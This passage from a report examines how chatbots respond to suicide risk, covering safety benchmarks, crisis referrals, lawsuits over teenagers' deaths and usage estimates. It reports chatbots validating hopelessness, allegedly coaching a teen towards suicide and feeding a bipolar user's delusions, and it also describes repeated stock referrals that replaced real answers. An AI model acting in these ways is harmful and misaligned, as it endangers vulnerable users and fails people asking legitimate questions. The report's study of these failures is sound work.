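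A crisis number is useful only if it works where the student lives. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test by Wojciech Pichowicz and colleagues of 29 chatbots, 24 designed for mental health support and five general-purpose. The researchers rated 15 marginal, 14 inadequate and none adequate. Of the 23 that suggested emergency care, 18 first gave numbers for another country. The results, published in August 2025, mostly describe specialised apps, and newer chatbots may do better. DistressBench would not reveal this fault, because its rubrics assume that the user is in the United States. A chatbot could earn full marks for giving 988 and still give that number to a student in Leeds, who needs a British one.

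A chatbot can also refer a student to help and still give harmful replies in the same conversation. *Researchers Posed as a Teen in Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2025) reports on a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as three 13-year-olds. One talked to ChatGPT about self-harm and suicide, another about an eating disorder and the third about substance misuse. The group judged 638 of ChatGPT's 1,200 replies (53%) harmful, although ChatGPT also recommended crisis lines and mental health support.

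That figure is probably much higher than a typical teenager would encounter. The researchers chose their prompts in advance and kept going when ChatGPT refused, and the group that judged the replies also campaigns for AI companies to face consequences. OpenAI responded that it trains ChatGPT to encourage anyone who expresses harmful thoughts to talk to a professional or a loved one, and that it was developing better ways to detect distress. The test still shows that counting referrals is not enough, because ChatGPT gave harmful advice as well as crisis lines.

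### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots recognise crises less often than most general-purpose ones and refer far fewer users to help. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared Replika and three Character.AI characters with Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 between May and July 2026. The researchers, from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through the public versions of these products. The simulated user had suicidal ideation without a plan in half of the conversations and was planning suicide in the other half.

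The companion chatbots averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation, such as agreeing with a hopeless belief or taking the place of professional care, compared with 5.0 for the general-purpose chatbots. The crisis referral rate was 5.4% for the companion chatbots and 82.9% for the general-purpose ones. Companion chatbots often responded without judgment, so a student might find them comforting and still never learn where to get help.

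Grok was an exception among the general-purpose chatbots. It recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations, but 82.5% of its conversations contained at least five harmful behaviours. The same was true of 16.7% of GPT-5.5's conversations and 10.0% of Claude Sonnet 5's, and both produced at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations.

Liao and colleagues used one model, GPT-5.4, to judge every conversation. Six experts reviewed the definitions it applied, but not its verdicts. Because GPT-5.4 is an OpenAI model, it might also rate OpenAI's own chatbot too highly. But such a bias would not easily explain the difference in referrals, because it is fairly simple to tell whether a reply mentions a crisis service. Zuromski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which companion chatbots also gave fewer referrals than general-purpose ones.

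### Simulated users and automated judges

None of these conversations involved a real student in distress. In early versions of the *VERA-MH* test (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), the simulated users wrote several polished paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the researchers changed the instructions to make them more realistic. For SAFE-Teen, clinicians compared two possible simulators and rated the chosen one "very realistic" in 7 of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other 5. No teenagers checked whether it sounded like them. Zuromski and colleagues found no studies of real conversations between young people and chatbots, so it is unknown how closely the simulated conversations resemble real ones.

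Automated judges could also give kind but unhelpful replies too much credit. Zuromski and colleagues describe research in which chatbots rated possible responses to suicidal statements more favourably than suicide experts did, especially when the responses sounded warm. The researchers behind both main tests therefore compared their automated judges with clinicians.

The clinicians did not always agree with each other. On a common scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three clinicians in DistressBench scored 0.64, and the clinicians in SAFE-Teen scored 0.55. The DistressBench judges' agreement with individual clinicians averaged 0.73. The SAFE-Teen judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions where both the judge and the majority rated a reply, their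 agreement was 0.66.

Agreement was higher in VERA-MH, which covers only suicide risk. It was 0.77 among clinicians and at least as high between clinicians and the judge. Belli and colleagues attribute this partly to dividing each judgement into narrow questions, most of them answered yes or no. This suggests that loosely worded criteria cause some of the disagreement in other tests.

In DistressBench, the clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply had recognised the user's distress. The instructions did not specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could show recognition by acting on it. This could have made the recognition-action gap unreliable, because measuring it depends on deciding when a model has recognised a crisis. But when Rein and colleagues recalculated the gap for a smaller set of conversations, it was 38.0% using the clinicians' majority verdicts and 38.6% using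 the judges' verdicts.

The overall scores are less trustworthy as a measure of how good a reply is. Clinicians judged that replies they would send met 66.5% of the items on average, while replies they would not send met 58.2%. That difference is small, and the clinicians barely agreed on which replies they would send, so a model that scores 75% on DistressBench may not give better support than one that scores 70%.

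Most of this research is in English and reflects American clinical practice. The Singapore comparison is a partial exception, since its simulated users drew on the country's four official languages and Singlish.

### When a coursework question contains no disclosure

DistressBench and SAFE-Teen were not designed for questions like the bipolar one, which contains no sign of distress. Every DistressBench conversation involves a user in some kind of distress, and SAFE-Teen's suicide criteria apply only when a teenager shows some sign of risk. A high score on either test does not show that a chatbot gives accurate facts about suicide, or that it adds a referral to a factual answer.

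VERA-MH comes slightly closer because 10 of its 100 simulated users have no suicide risk and serve as a control group. But when the judge finds no risk in a conversation, it marks the criteria as not relevant and stops, so the test doesn't reward a good answer to such a user or penalize an unnecessary referral.

None of the tests measures how often chatbots alarm people who are not at risk, so a chatbot that treated every psychology student as a potential emergency could still do well on most of the criteria. The clinicians who helped calibrate SAFE-Teen found it hard to agree on how to ask about risk without raising worries that the teenager did not have.

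The results become relevant as soon as the student adds something personal. "My brother has just come out of hospital. Why do people with bipolar disorder have a high risk of suicide?" contains a hint, and chatbots handled hints poorly in SAFE-Teen. A conversation can also change gradually. One of the simulated teenagers started using the chatbot for homework ten months earlier and had talked to it every night since. DistressBench suggests that most chatbots will recognise a clear disclosure in a student's second or third message and point to some kind of help, though perhaps not the most useful kind.

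A chatbot that refers only people it recognises as at risk would give no referral to a student who has considered suicide but asks only the bipolar question, even if it scored perfectly on all of these tests.

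## Should a factual answer include a route to help, and what would a good one say?

A factual answer about suicide risk should probably end with a short, specific referral. Nobody appears to have tested this on students who ask factual questions, so this recommendation is based on research into news reports, crisis lines and adults in distress.

### Why a homework answer might need a referral

Some people who ask factual questions are in trouble. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, surveyed 53 American adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. About 11% had asked it for information about symptoms. One, whose depression had worsened despite medication, asked, "how can I tell if a 41 year old woman has undiagnosed bipolar?" A rule that added a referral to every answer about suicide would have missed this question, which mentions only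 bipolar disorder.

An extra line pointing to help takes very little time to read. Suppose 1,000 students ask the bipolar question, and 16% of them, or 160, have seriously considered suicide in the past year, which is roughly the share among American high-school students in 2025. If each student spends five seconds reading the line, the whole group spends less than an hour and a half. If one in 100 of the 160 ever used it, one or two students would reach help that they might not have found otherwise. The "one in 100" is a guess and could be too high, but even a small benefit would justify five seconds of reading. The line could also help a student who is worried about a friend or a parent.

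### What the guidance for journalists recommends

Journalists have faced the same question for decades. Safe messaging is guidance on speaking publicly about suicide in a way that lowers the risk of imitation and encourages people to seek help. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), the fourth version of its guide for the media, recommends that every story about suicide include information on where to get help, preferably at the beginning but otherwise at the end. It advises journalists to list only a few services, because a long list can leave readers unsure which to contact. It also recommends checking the contact details regularly and choosing services open day and night where those exist.

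The guide also warns against reducing a suicide to a single cause and advises journalists to explain rates in ways the public can understand. It recommends plain facts over "myths versus facts" articles, because readers tend to remember the myths.

Much of this advice is based on evidence that some news reports lead to imitation. In the 1970s, the researcher Phillips compared months when American newspapers put a suicide on the front page with months when they did not. Suicides rose in 26 of the 33 months with such a story. If rises and falls had been equally likely, 26 or more rises would occur about once in 1,500 times. More than 100 studies have followed. Together, the stronger ones show an average rise of 13% in suicides in the month or two after sensational coverage of a celebrity's death by suicide, although the size of the rise varies greatly from case to case. Young people and people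 with mental health conditions seem especially vulnerable.

Stories about people who got through a suicidal crisis seem to have the opposite effect. The guide cites eight randomised trials that found benefits from material about coping and prevention, and a meta-analysis that found a small reduction in suicidal thoughts among vulnerable audiences. The closest evidence on publicising a phone number comes from a song by the American rapper Logic whose title is the national crisis line's number. During the 34 days when the song attracted the most attention, the line received about 9,000 more calls than expected (6.9%), and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected (5.5%). But the guide treats the song as a message of hope and recovery, so the number alone may not explain these changes.

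Unlike a news story, a chatbot's answer to the bipolar question is private and describes nobody's death, so it gives a reader no one to imitate. The studies in the guide mostly tested whole stories or whole sets of reporting rules, so they cannot show what contact details achieve on their own. The guidance therefore supports a referral as a sensible precaution but doesn't show that it would prevent harm. Its advice on single causes and on explaining rates applies more directly to a chatbot, because the constructed reply makes mistakes on both.

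### Whether raising the subject could do harm

Research gives little support to the worry a school or company might have that mentioning a crisis line could put the idea of suicide into a student's head. The World Health Organization lists this idea as a myth and states that talking openly about suicide does not lead someone to take their life. The student who asks the bipolar question has also already raised the subject of suicide.

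In a 2015 survey described in the review *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide*, 65% of ethics committee members feared that studies of suicide might increase participants' risk. The review concludes that discussing suicide with patients often reduces their distress and suicidal thoughts. In one study of 20 people with bipolar disorder, 17 said talking about suicide had not distressed them. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, published in September 2026, also cites meta-analyses and reviews that found no sign of harm from asking about suicide.

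In these studies, a clinician or researcher usually asked the question and could respond to the answer. A chatbot that asks a student about suicidal thoughts may respond badly to a yes, as the tests of teenage conversations showed. The research is therefore reassuring about a line that mentions help, but less so about a chatbot that begins an assessment.

### Why people may ignore a referral

None of the 53 people surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues reported contacting a crisis line after talking to a chatbot, even when the chatbot had repeatedly suggested one. Some felt frustrated or dismissed. One complained that "it mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. More than half of the group had never tried a crisis line. A third had chosen a chatbot because they feared being judged, and a quarter because they did not want to be a burden, so advice to call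 a crisis line was unlikely to appeal to them.

This is a warning about stock referrals, but the survey cannot show how often they fail. The researchers recruited only people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, which excluded anyone who had gone straight to a crisis line. The published results do not give the number of participants who received a referral. Only four people described active suicidal thoughts. Others had quarrelled with a partner or lost a parent, and may not have thought a crisis line was meant for them. The sample of 53 is also small. If one in 20 such people called a crisis line, a group that size would still include no callers about 7% of the time.

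After the conversation, 20% of them sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. There was no comparison group, so the chatbot may not have caused this, but the result suggests that some people who would never phone a crisis line will talk to someone they know. A referral that gives only a phone number would leave out the kind of help those people used.

Search engines and social media have shown help banners for years, but Ajmani and colleagues cite studies in which referrals from search results did little to increase the use of crisis lines. More active approaches have had better results. On Tumblr, researchers offered a short self-help exercise to people who searched for terms related to suicide or self-harm, and it reduced self-hatred. Zuromski and colleagues describe other promising online interventions, which asked people what was stopping them from seeking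 help and then addressed that obstacle. Nobody has tested whether a chatbot can do the same. Chatbot companies have not published their data on how many users click on a suggested service.

There is some evidence that young people follow chatbots' referrals. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, reports that more young people are contacting an Irish messaging service after chatbots referred them to it. The service says they are more distressed and take longer to calm. Because a helpline hears only from people who get in touch, its experience cannot show what share of referrals work, but it does show that some do, and that some of the people who follow them badly need help.

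Repeating the same referral is another problem. A student researching an essay might ask 15 questions in an evening, and would probably stop noticing it after the second or third answer. If the student later disclosed suicidal thoughts, the referral might look like more boilerplate. A referral can also replace the answer, as it often did in early versions of ChatGPT. A single referral after a full answer avoids both problems.

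### What crisis lines achieve

A referral is worth including only if the service it points to helps. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and judged 80% of the evidence to be at high risk of bias. In one study, two raters listened to 100 recorded calls to Kids Helpline, an Australian service. Callers' suicidal thoughts and general mental state improved significantly during the call, although 14% of callers were still suicidal when it ended.

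The quality of calls varies. Researchers who listened to 1,431 calls to an American network found that helpers did not ask about suicidal thoughts in half of them, and that 15.6% fell below minimum standards. The strongest study in the review, a randomised trial covering 1,507 calls, found that the odds of a caller seeming less suicidal by the end were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had taken a course in suicide intervention. The trial compared counsellors who had taken the course with those who had not, so it shows that training helps but does not measure how much calling helps compared with not calling.

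Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in a newer review of research on adults, *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*. They found 16 studies of telephone or text-based crisis support. Distress and suicidal thoughts fell consistently in the short term, except in a study of a moderated online forum, where 12% of users felt worse afterwards. The review did not grade the quality of the studies. Many only compared people before and after the contact, and people tend to call when they feel at their worst, so some would have felt better a few hours later without calling. Zuromski and colleagues report that most evidence on young people who text a crisis service concerns short-term distress, and that there is too little to say whether suicidal thoughts or behaviour decrease.

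The best evidence on deaths comes from the United States, which replaced its crisis line's ten-digit number with 988 in July 2022. People have contacted the line 17.7 million times since then, according to *Implementation of Safety Planning at 988 Crisis Centers in Missouri*. In April 2026, Vishal Patel and colleagues published a study that used earlier trends to estimate how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change. Through 2024, there were 35,529 deaths, 11% fewer than the 39,901 expected, AJMC (2026) reports.

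Deaths fell by 18.2% in the ten states where use of the line grew most and by 10.6% in the ten where it grew least. The difference is consistent with the line preventing suicides, but the fall in the second group suggests that something else was also lowering suicides across the country. Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a policy researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, points out that the states with the most growth may also have invested more in other kinds of prevention.

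Ueda-Ballmer's survey of adults under 50 found that far more named generative AI than 988 as a possible source of support, so a chatbot that mentioned 988 would be telling some users about it for the first time. Scientific American also reports that many people worry that calling could lead to forced hospitalisation, which a 2024 white paper found to be rare. If a student gave this worry as a reason for not calling, a chatbot could say that forced hospitalisation is rare.

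The evidence supports telling a student that a crisis line can help someone through a bad night, but not promising that calling will prevent a suicide.

### Five ways to respond

A chatbot that has just answered the bipolar question could do one of five things.

| Option | What the student would see | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No referral | Only the facts | Nothing |
| Fixed line | The name and number of a crisis line | Knowing the student's country |
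| Gentle check-in | A question such as "Is this for coursework, or is it closer to home?" | A chatbot that responds well to the answer |
| Named person at school | The name of the counsellor or safeguarding lead, and how to reach them | A school that supplies the details and gives that person time |
| Direct connection | A button that opens a chat with a crisis counsellor | An agreement with a crisis service, and a counsellor who is free |

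Leaving out the referral suits most students and avoids the problem of repetition. It fails those who are at risk and have told nobody.

A fixed line about where to get help is the easiest option to build and check. England's standards for AI products in schools already call for always pointing learners to human help. But a fixed line can read like a legal notice.

The clinicians and mental health advocates whom Ajmani and colleagues interviewed preferred something closer to a check-in, in which the chatbot helps the user think of someone to talk to or practise what to say. The researchers call these exchanges "bridge conversations" because they prepare a person to approach another human. The idea is promising for someone who has disclosed distress, but it comes from interviews and nobody has yet tested it as a treatment. After a homework question, a check-in could feel intrusive, especially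 if it came before the facts. An invitation that the student can ignore is less intrusive than a question that seems to require an answer.

A named person at school may be more useful than a national number, because the student might already know and trust them. But the student can't reach that person at midnight or during the holidays, and the name goes out of date when staff leave. Some students will also avoid school staff because they fear their parents will find out. Zuromski and colleagues warn that contact with parents can itself be dangerous for some young people, so a chatbot should not insist on it.

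OpenAI has added a related feature to ChatGPT that lets users give the details of a trusted person for it to contact if they are in distress. Chatterjee reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (2026) that the feature was difficult to find and could be hard for someone in crisis to set up. It would work better if people set it up while they were well, but a student who has only used ChatGPT for essays has little reason to do so.

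Some chatbots already let users contact a crisis line from inside the conversation, so students don't have to find a number and call it. If the chatbot itself transferred users to a counsellor, someone would have to decide what happens when no counsellor is free and who is responsible if the transfer fails. A transfer also seems out of proportion to a factual question, and students who tried it out of curiosity could take up counsellors' time.

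For the bipolar question, the best response is probably a full answer followed by one line that mentions a trusted person and a crisis line. A chatbot supplied by a school can add the counsellor's name. The check-in and the direct connection make more sense once a student has said something that hints at distress.

### A rewritten reply

The reply below is this report's own proposal for a student in the UK, and nobody has tested it. It answers the same question as the constructed reply.

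> People with bipolar disorder die by suicide more often than other people, although most do not die this way. In a 2011 Danish study by Nordentoft and colleagues, about 8% of men and 5% of women with bipolar disorder died by suicide within 36 years of first contacting mental health services, compared with under 1% of people with no psychiatric contact. There is no single cause, and researchers cannot yet fully explain the difference. The evidence is strongest for periods of depression, which are part of the illness. Alcohol and drug problems also go with a higher risk, but they may partly result from distress. Changes in brain chemicals such as serotonin may play a part, though nobody has shown that they cause suicide. Treatment helps, and many people with bipolar disorder are well for long periods. If you're asking because of yourself or someone close to you, you could talk to a person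 you trust, such as a relative, teacher or doctor. You can also call Samaritans free on 116 123, day or night.

The revised answer replaces "up to 20%" with a percentage that has a place, a date, a time span and a comparison group. A reader who has the diagnosis learns from the first sentence, before seeing any number, that most people with it do not die by suicide. Including the figure helps because a student writing an essay will probably look for one next and may find a less reliable one, though a chatbot could leave it out, since the student asked only why the risk is high. When a newer study of the same kind exists, it should replace the Danish one.

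The reply explains the causes in order from best supported to least, and puts each doubt next to the claim it applies to. It doesn't call the serotonin theory a myth, because readers might remember the theory and forget the correction. Putting depression first also helps a reader who has it, because doctors can treat depression.

**Treatment and recovery.** The constructed reply did not mention treatment or recovery. The new sentence is included because it is true and because a reader who already feels low should not be left with only a list of dangers. The trials of coping stories used much fuller material, so a single sentence may do nothing to reduce suicidal thoughts. The new sentence does not name lithium because the evidence on whether it prevents suicide is disputed, and a short claim either way could influence someone who takes it.

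The referral replaces "It is important to seek support" with two things a student can do. It opens with "if" to avoid assuming that the student is unwell and to include someone worried about a friend. It mentions people before the phone number because the adults in the American survey were more willing to talk to someone they knew. It gives only one crisis line, in keeping with the World Health Organization's advice to keep such lists short.

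The guide recommends putting the help details at the beginning. They come last in this reply because a student who asks a factual question and first sees a crisis number may feel brushed off. The reply is short enough for most students to reach the end, but in a much longer answer the referral should come sooner.

For a student in the United States, the last sentence would be "You can also call or text 988, day or night." If the chatbot does not know where the student is, it can give both numbers, say which country each one serves, and add that people elsewhere can call their local emergency number if they are in immediate danger. The company needs to check these details regularly.

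The chatbot need not repeat the referral if the student's next question is also plainly about coursework. If the student writes, "My brother has just come out of hospital," the chatbot should respond to that and ask how they are both doing. Repeating the same two sentences would be the kind of stock reply that people in crisis found dismissive.

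## What harm to vulnerable users has been shown?

Several people have died by suicide after long, personal conversations with chatbots, and their families have sued the companies. No court appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. Company data and user surveys show how many people in distress turn to chatbots and how many say it helped, but they cannot show what would have happened if those people hadn't used one.

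Anyone who finds these accounts distressing can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

### Two teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024, after months of talking to a companion chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida that October. The judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and rejected the company's argument that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge decides whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true, not whether they are true.

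In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed some of Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders, agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. The companies did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and painful, so the agreement is not evidence that the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

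Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and isolated him from the people who loved him. OpenAI responded in court in November that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he first used it.

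Neither argument rules out that ChatGPT contributed. A harmful reply could badly hurt someone who already has suicidal thoughts. A count of referrals also leaves out everything else the chatbot wrote, which in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test included harmful advice. If OpenAI's count is right, it also shows that repeating a referral may not be enough.

Zuromski and colleagues present both deaths as demonstrating serious harm, and state as fact that a chatbot discouraged the 16-year-old from telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. They cite a foundation named after him for his case and a radio report about bereaved parents for Setzer's. Those accounts may well be accurate, but readers of a scientific journal could mistake them for court findings.

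### The other families' cases

Raine's case is now part of a coordinated group of lawsuits in San Francisco (court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The group had grown to 33 suits by December 2026 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved the families' lead lawyers only in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026), so the litigation is at an early stage.

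One dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can rely on strict liability, which means they must prove that a defect caused harm but not that OpenAI was careless. Courts have disagreed about similar questions in cases against social media companies. According to the National Law Review, a California court found Facebook more like a service, while a federal court considered each of a platform's functions separately. In either case, the families will have to show that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

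A federal judge let a related case go ahead in April 2026. It concerns a man who killed his mother and then died by suicide. The judge ruled on procedural grounds, finding that the state proceedings would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Mathias Habib's case began the most like ordinary student use. The 15-year-old from Lebanon, who died by suicide in April 2026, had started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. His family alleges that the conversations changed after he mentioned a book about the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, and that ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas he had not asked about. They also allege that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts.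 His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that ChatGPT had made his son believe that someone with his character was bound to suffer.

These allegations, which have not been tested at trial, describe a gradual shift from coursework to personal despair rather than harm caused by a single homework answer. A safeguard that judged each message separately could easily miss such a shift.

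### Suits by US states

State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law, have brought their own cases. Bloomberg Law describes the two against Character.AI in *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) and *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix analyse those against OpenAI in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

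| Filed | States | Company | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | The company preyed on children and led them to self-harm |
| May 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character.AI | A chatbot claimed to be a licensed doctor |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI | Much the same as in the October suits |
| 14 October 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | The company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children |

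The states coordinated the eight October suits and share lawyers, and long passages are identical, so the suits are not eight independent investigations. Their main claim is that OpenAI deceived the public, so the states could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The harms they allege include ChatGPT failing to discourage suicide, encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice.

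OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). Those teenagers may also use it for other things, and Habib's family says he too began by using it for schoolwork.

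All the incidents in the October suits may have happened before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide. The states say it is far from clear that the new version is any safer.

### How many users are in danger

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* reports about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

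OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, or that its users are at higher risk than other people. About 5.2% of American adults have serious thoughts of suicide in a year, according to figures that *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites. The yearly share of ChatGPT users could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people were counted every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they were entirely different people each week. OpenAI's figure also covers only people who revealed signs of suicidal planning or intent to the chatbot, and such signs are rarer than suicidal thoughts.

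Because so few users show these signs, small detection errors can change the estimate a lot. If OpenAI's method wrongly counted one in every 1,000 users who showed no such signs, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.15%. If it missed people who only hinted at their distress, as chatbots did in the tests with simulated teenagers, the true number would be higher.

ChatGPT also has so many users that some will die by suicide soon after using it, whether or not it affects them. At the worldwide rate of about 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a group of 800 million would have about 72,000 a year, though this is only a rough guide because ChatGPT's users differ from the world population in age and country. A list of deaths among users, however long, therefore cannot establish that chatbots raise the risk. The case against the companies has to rest on what the chatbots wrote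 and how the person responded.

### Real conversations with a mental health chatbot

Stamatis and colleagues studied what a chatbot wrote to real people at risk. They randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December 2025, all with Ash, the mental health chatbot that rarely gave direct answers to the 30 test questions. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

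A separate safety program scans Ash's conversations for signs of suicide risk and self-harm. The researchers had a language model check each conversation four times to find out what happened when this program missed something. The model flagged 800 conversations as possibly involving risk, and the safety program had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed signs of risk in 80. In 77 of those, Ash itself had given the user crisis resources. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. One of these three users later commented that the urge to self-harm had gone away after the conversation.

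The paper gives the failure rate as 0.38%, or three in 800 conversations, but the clinicians found no risk in 264 of those. A stricter measure is Ash's failure rate in the 80 conversations where the safety program missed a real risk. Ash failed in three of them, or 3.75%.

Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random from the full 20,000, without knowing how the language model had judged them. Six contained signs of risk, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of conversations. That figure covers all conversations, and only about 1% of them involved any risk. Six successes out of six are statistically compatible with Ash failing up to about 46% of the people at risk, although the larger check suggests that it does much better.

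These results are encouraging for Ash, and they come from people who were really in distress. The study measured only whether Ash provided crisis resources, not whether anyone used them or was safer a week later. It included no real conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which students are more likely to use for coursework.

### Bipolar disorder and mania

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania. Like the suicide figure, this estimate does not show whether ChatGPT played a part.

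A man with bipolar disorder alleges in a San Francisco lawsuit that he told ChatGPT about intense delusions, and that it drew him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). The suit also blames the chatbot for encouraging manic thinking and behaviour (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

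People in a manic episode may feel certain of an idea that alarms everyone around them. A friend might notice that they have hardly slept and call their doctor. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might instead help them develop the idea. Researchers have documented this tendency in general use, but Zuromski and colleagues say nobody has examined it in conversations involving suicide risk.

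Long nights of typing to a chatbot could also be an early symptom of an episode rather than its cause. To tell which, researchers would need to know about the person's mood, sleep and chatbot use before the episode began.

Reports on individual patients and searches of psychiatric records can show that someone became ill while using a chatbot heavily. They can alert doctors to ask about chatbot use and show that the problem deserves study, but they can't establish how often it occurs. Clinicians have little reason to write down that a patient used ChatGPT and nothing happened, so records are likely to contain far more bad experiences than uneventful ones.

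### Users who say a chatbot helped

In a survey of 1,006 adult students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3%, or about 30 people, reported that it had helped them with suicidal thoughts or behavior. Zuromski and colleagues describe this benefit as preventing a suicide attempt, whereas the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes it as halting suicidal thoughts. The difference matters because most people who have suicidal thoughts do not attempt suicide. The review also rates the survey as high concern for bias.

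The students' answers, even if sincere, can't show whether Replika prevented an attempt. The students could report what they thought and felt, but not what they would have done without the chatbot. Suicidal crises often pass, and some of these students might have called a friend instead. The survey also reached only people who were using Replika, so it would have missed anyone who had quit because it made them feel worse and anyone who had died.

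Many more young people say chatbots give them useful advice. In a RAND survey, 92% of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it helpful. But the 92% figure may mostly reflect everyday worries, which the survey also covered. People can also find a wrong reply helpful. A student who received the constructed reply about bipolar disorder might well have rated it helpful because it was quick and fluent, without knowing that its figure was misleading and the cause it gave was unproven.

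Thirty students in one survey believed a chatbot had helped them through a suicidal crisis. Their reports deserve some weight, so we can't assume that removing chatbots would make everyone safer. But users' satisfaction doesn't prove that chatbots are safe, because the people most likely to be harmed are a small minority whose experience would barely change an average.

The evidence is firmer for some chatbots designed for health care. In a small randomised trial, patients who used a purpose-built chatbot in hospital emergency departments received more evidence-based care. Because patients were assigned at random, the chatbot probably caused the difference. But hospital staff were nearby, and the main result concerned the care patients received, so the trial cannot show how a general-purpose chatbot affects a teenager alone at home.

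### The missing outcome studies

In August 2026, Zuromski and colleagues reported that no prospective study, which recruits people and then follows them over time, had examined how chatbots affect young people's suicide risk, willingness to seek help or use of treatment. Companies and legislators have therefore been making rules for chatbots without the most direct evidence about their safety.

Unhappy teenagers have more reason to ask chatbots for support, so those who do would probably have more suicidal thoughts than those who don't, even if chatbots had no effect on them. Simply comparing the two groups could therefore make a harmless or mildly helpful chatbot look dangerous.

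The researchers propose following adolescents at high risk, such as those who have been in hospital with suicidal thoughts. Several times a day, participants would answer short questions about their mood, any suicidal thoughts and where they had sought support, including from chatbots. With their permission, researchers could match these answers with their chatbot conversations. This would help show whether a teenager's mood fell before or after a conversation. It would not prove that the chatbot caused the change, because a quarrel at home could both lower a teenager's mood and lead them to use a chatbot.

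Such a study would also need enough participants to measure the effect on different groups separately. A chatbot might help a teenager who has nobody else to talk to and harm one who would otherwise have told a parent. If both happened equally often, the average effect would be close to zero, and chatbots would wrongly appear to make no difference in a small study.

### Could a single factual answer do harm?

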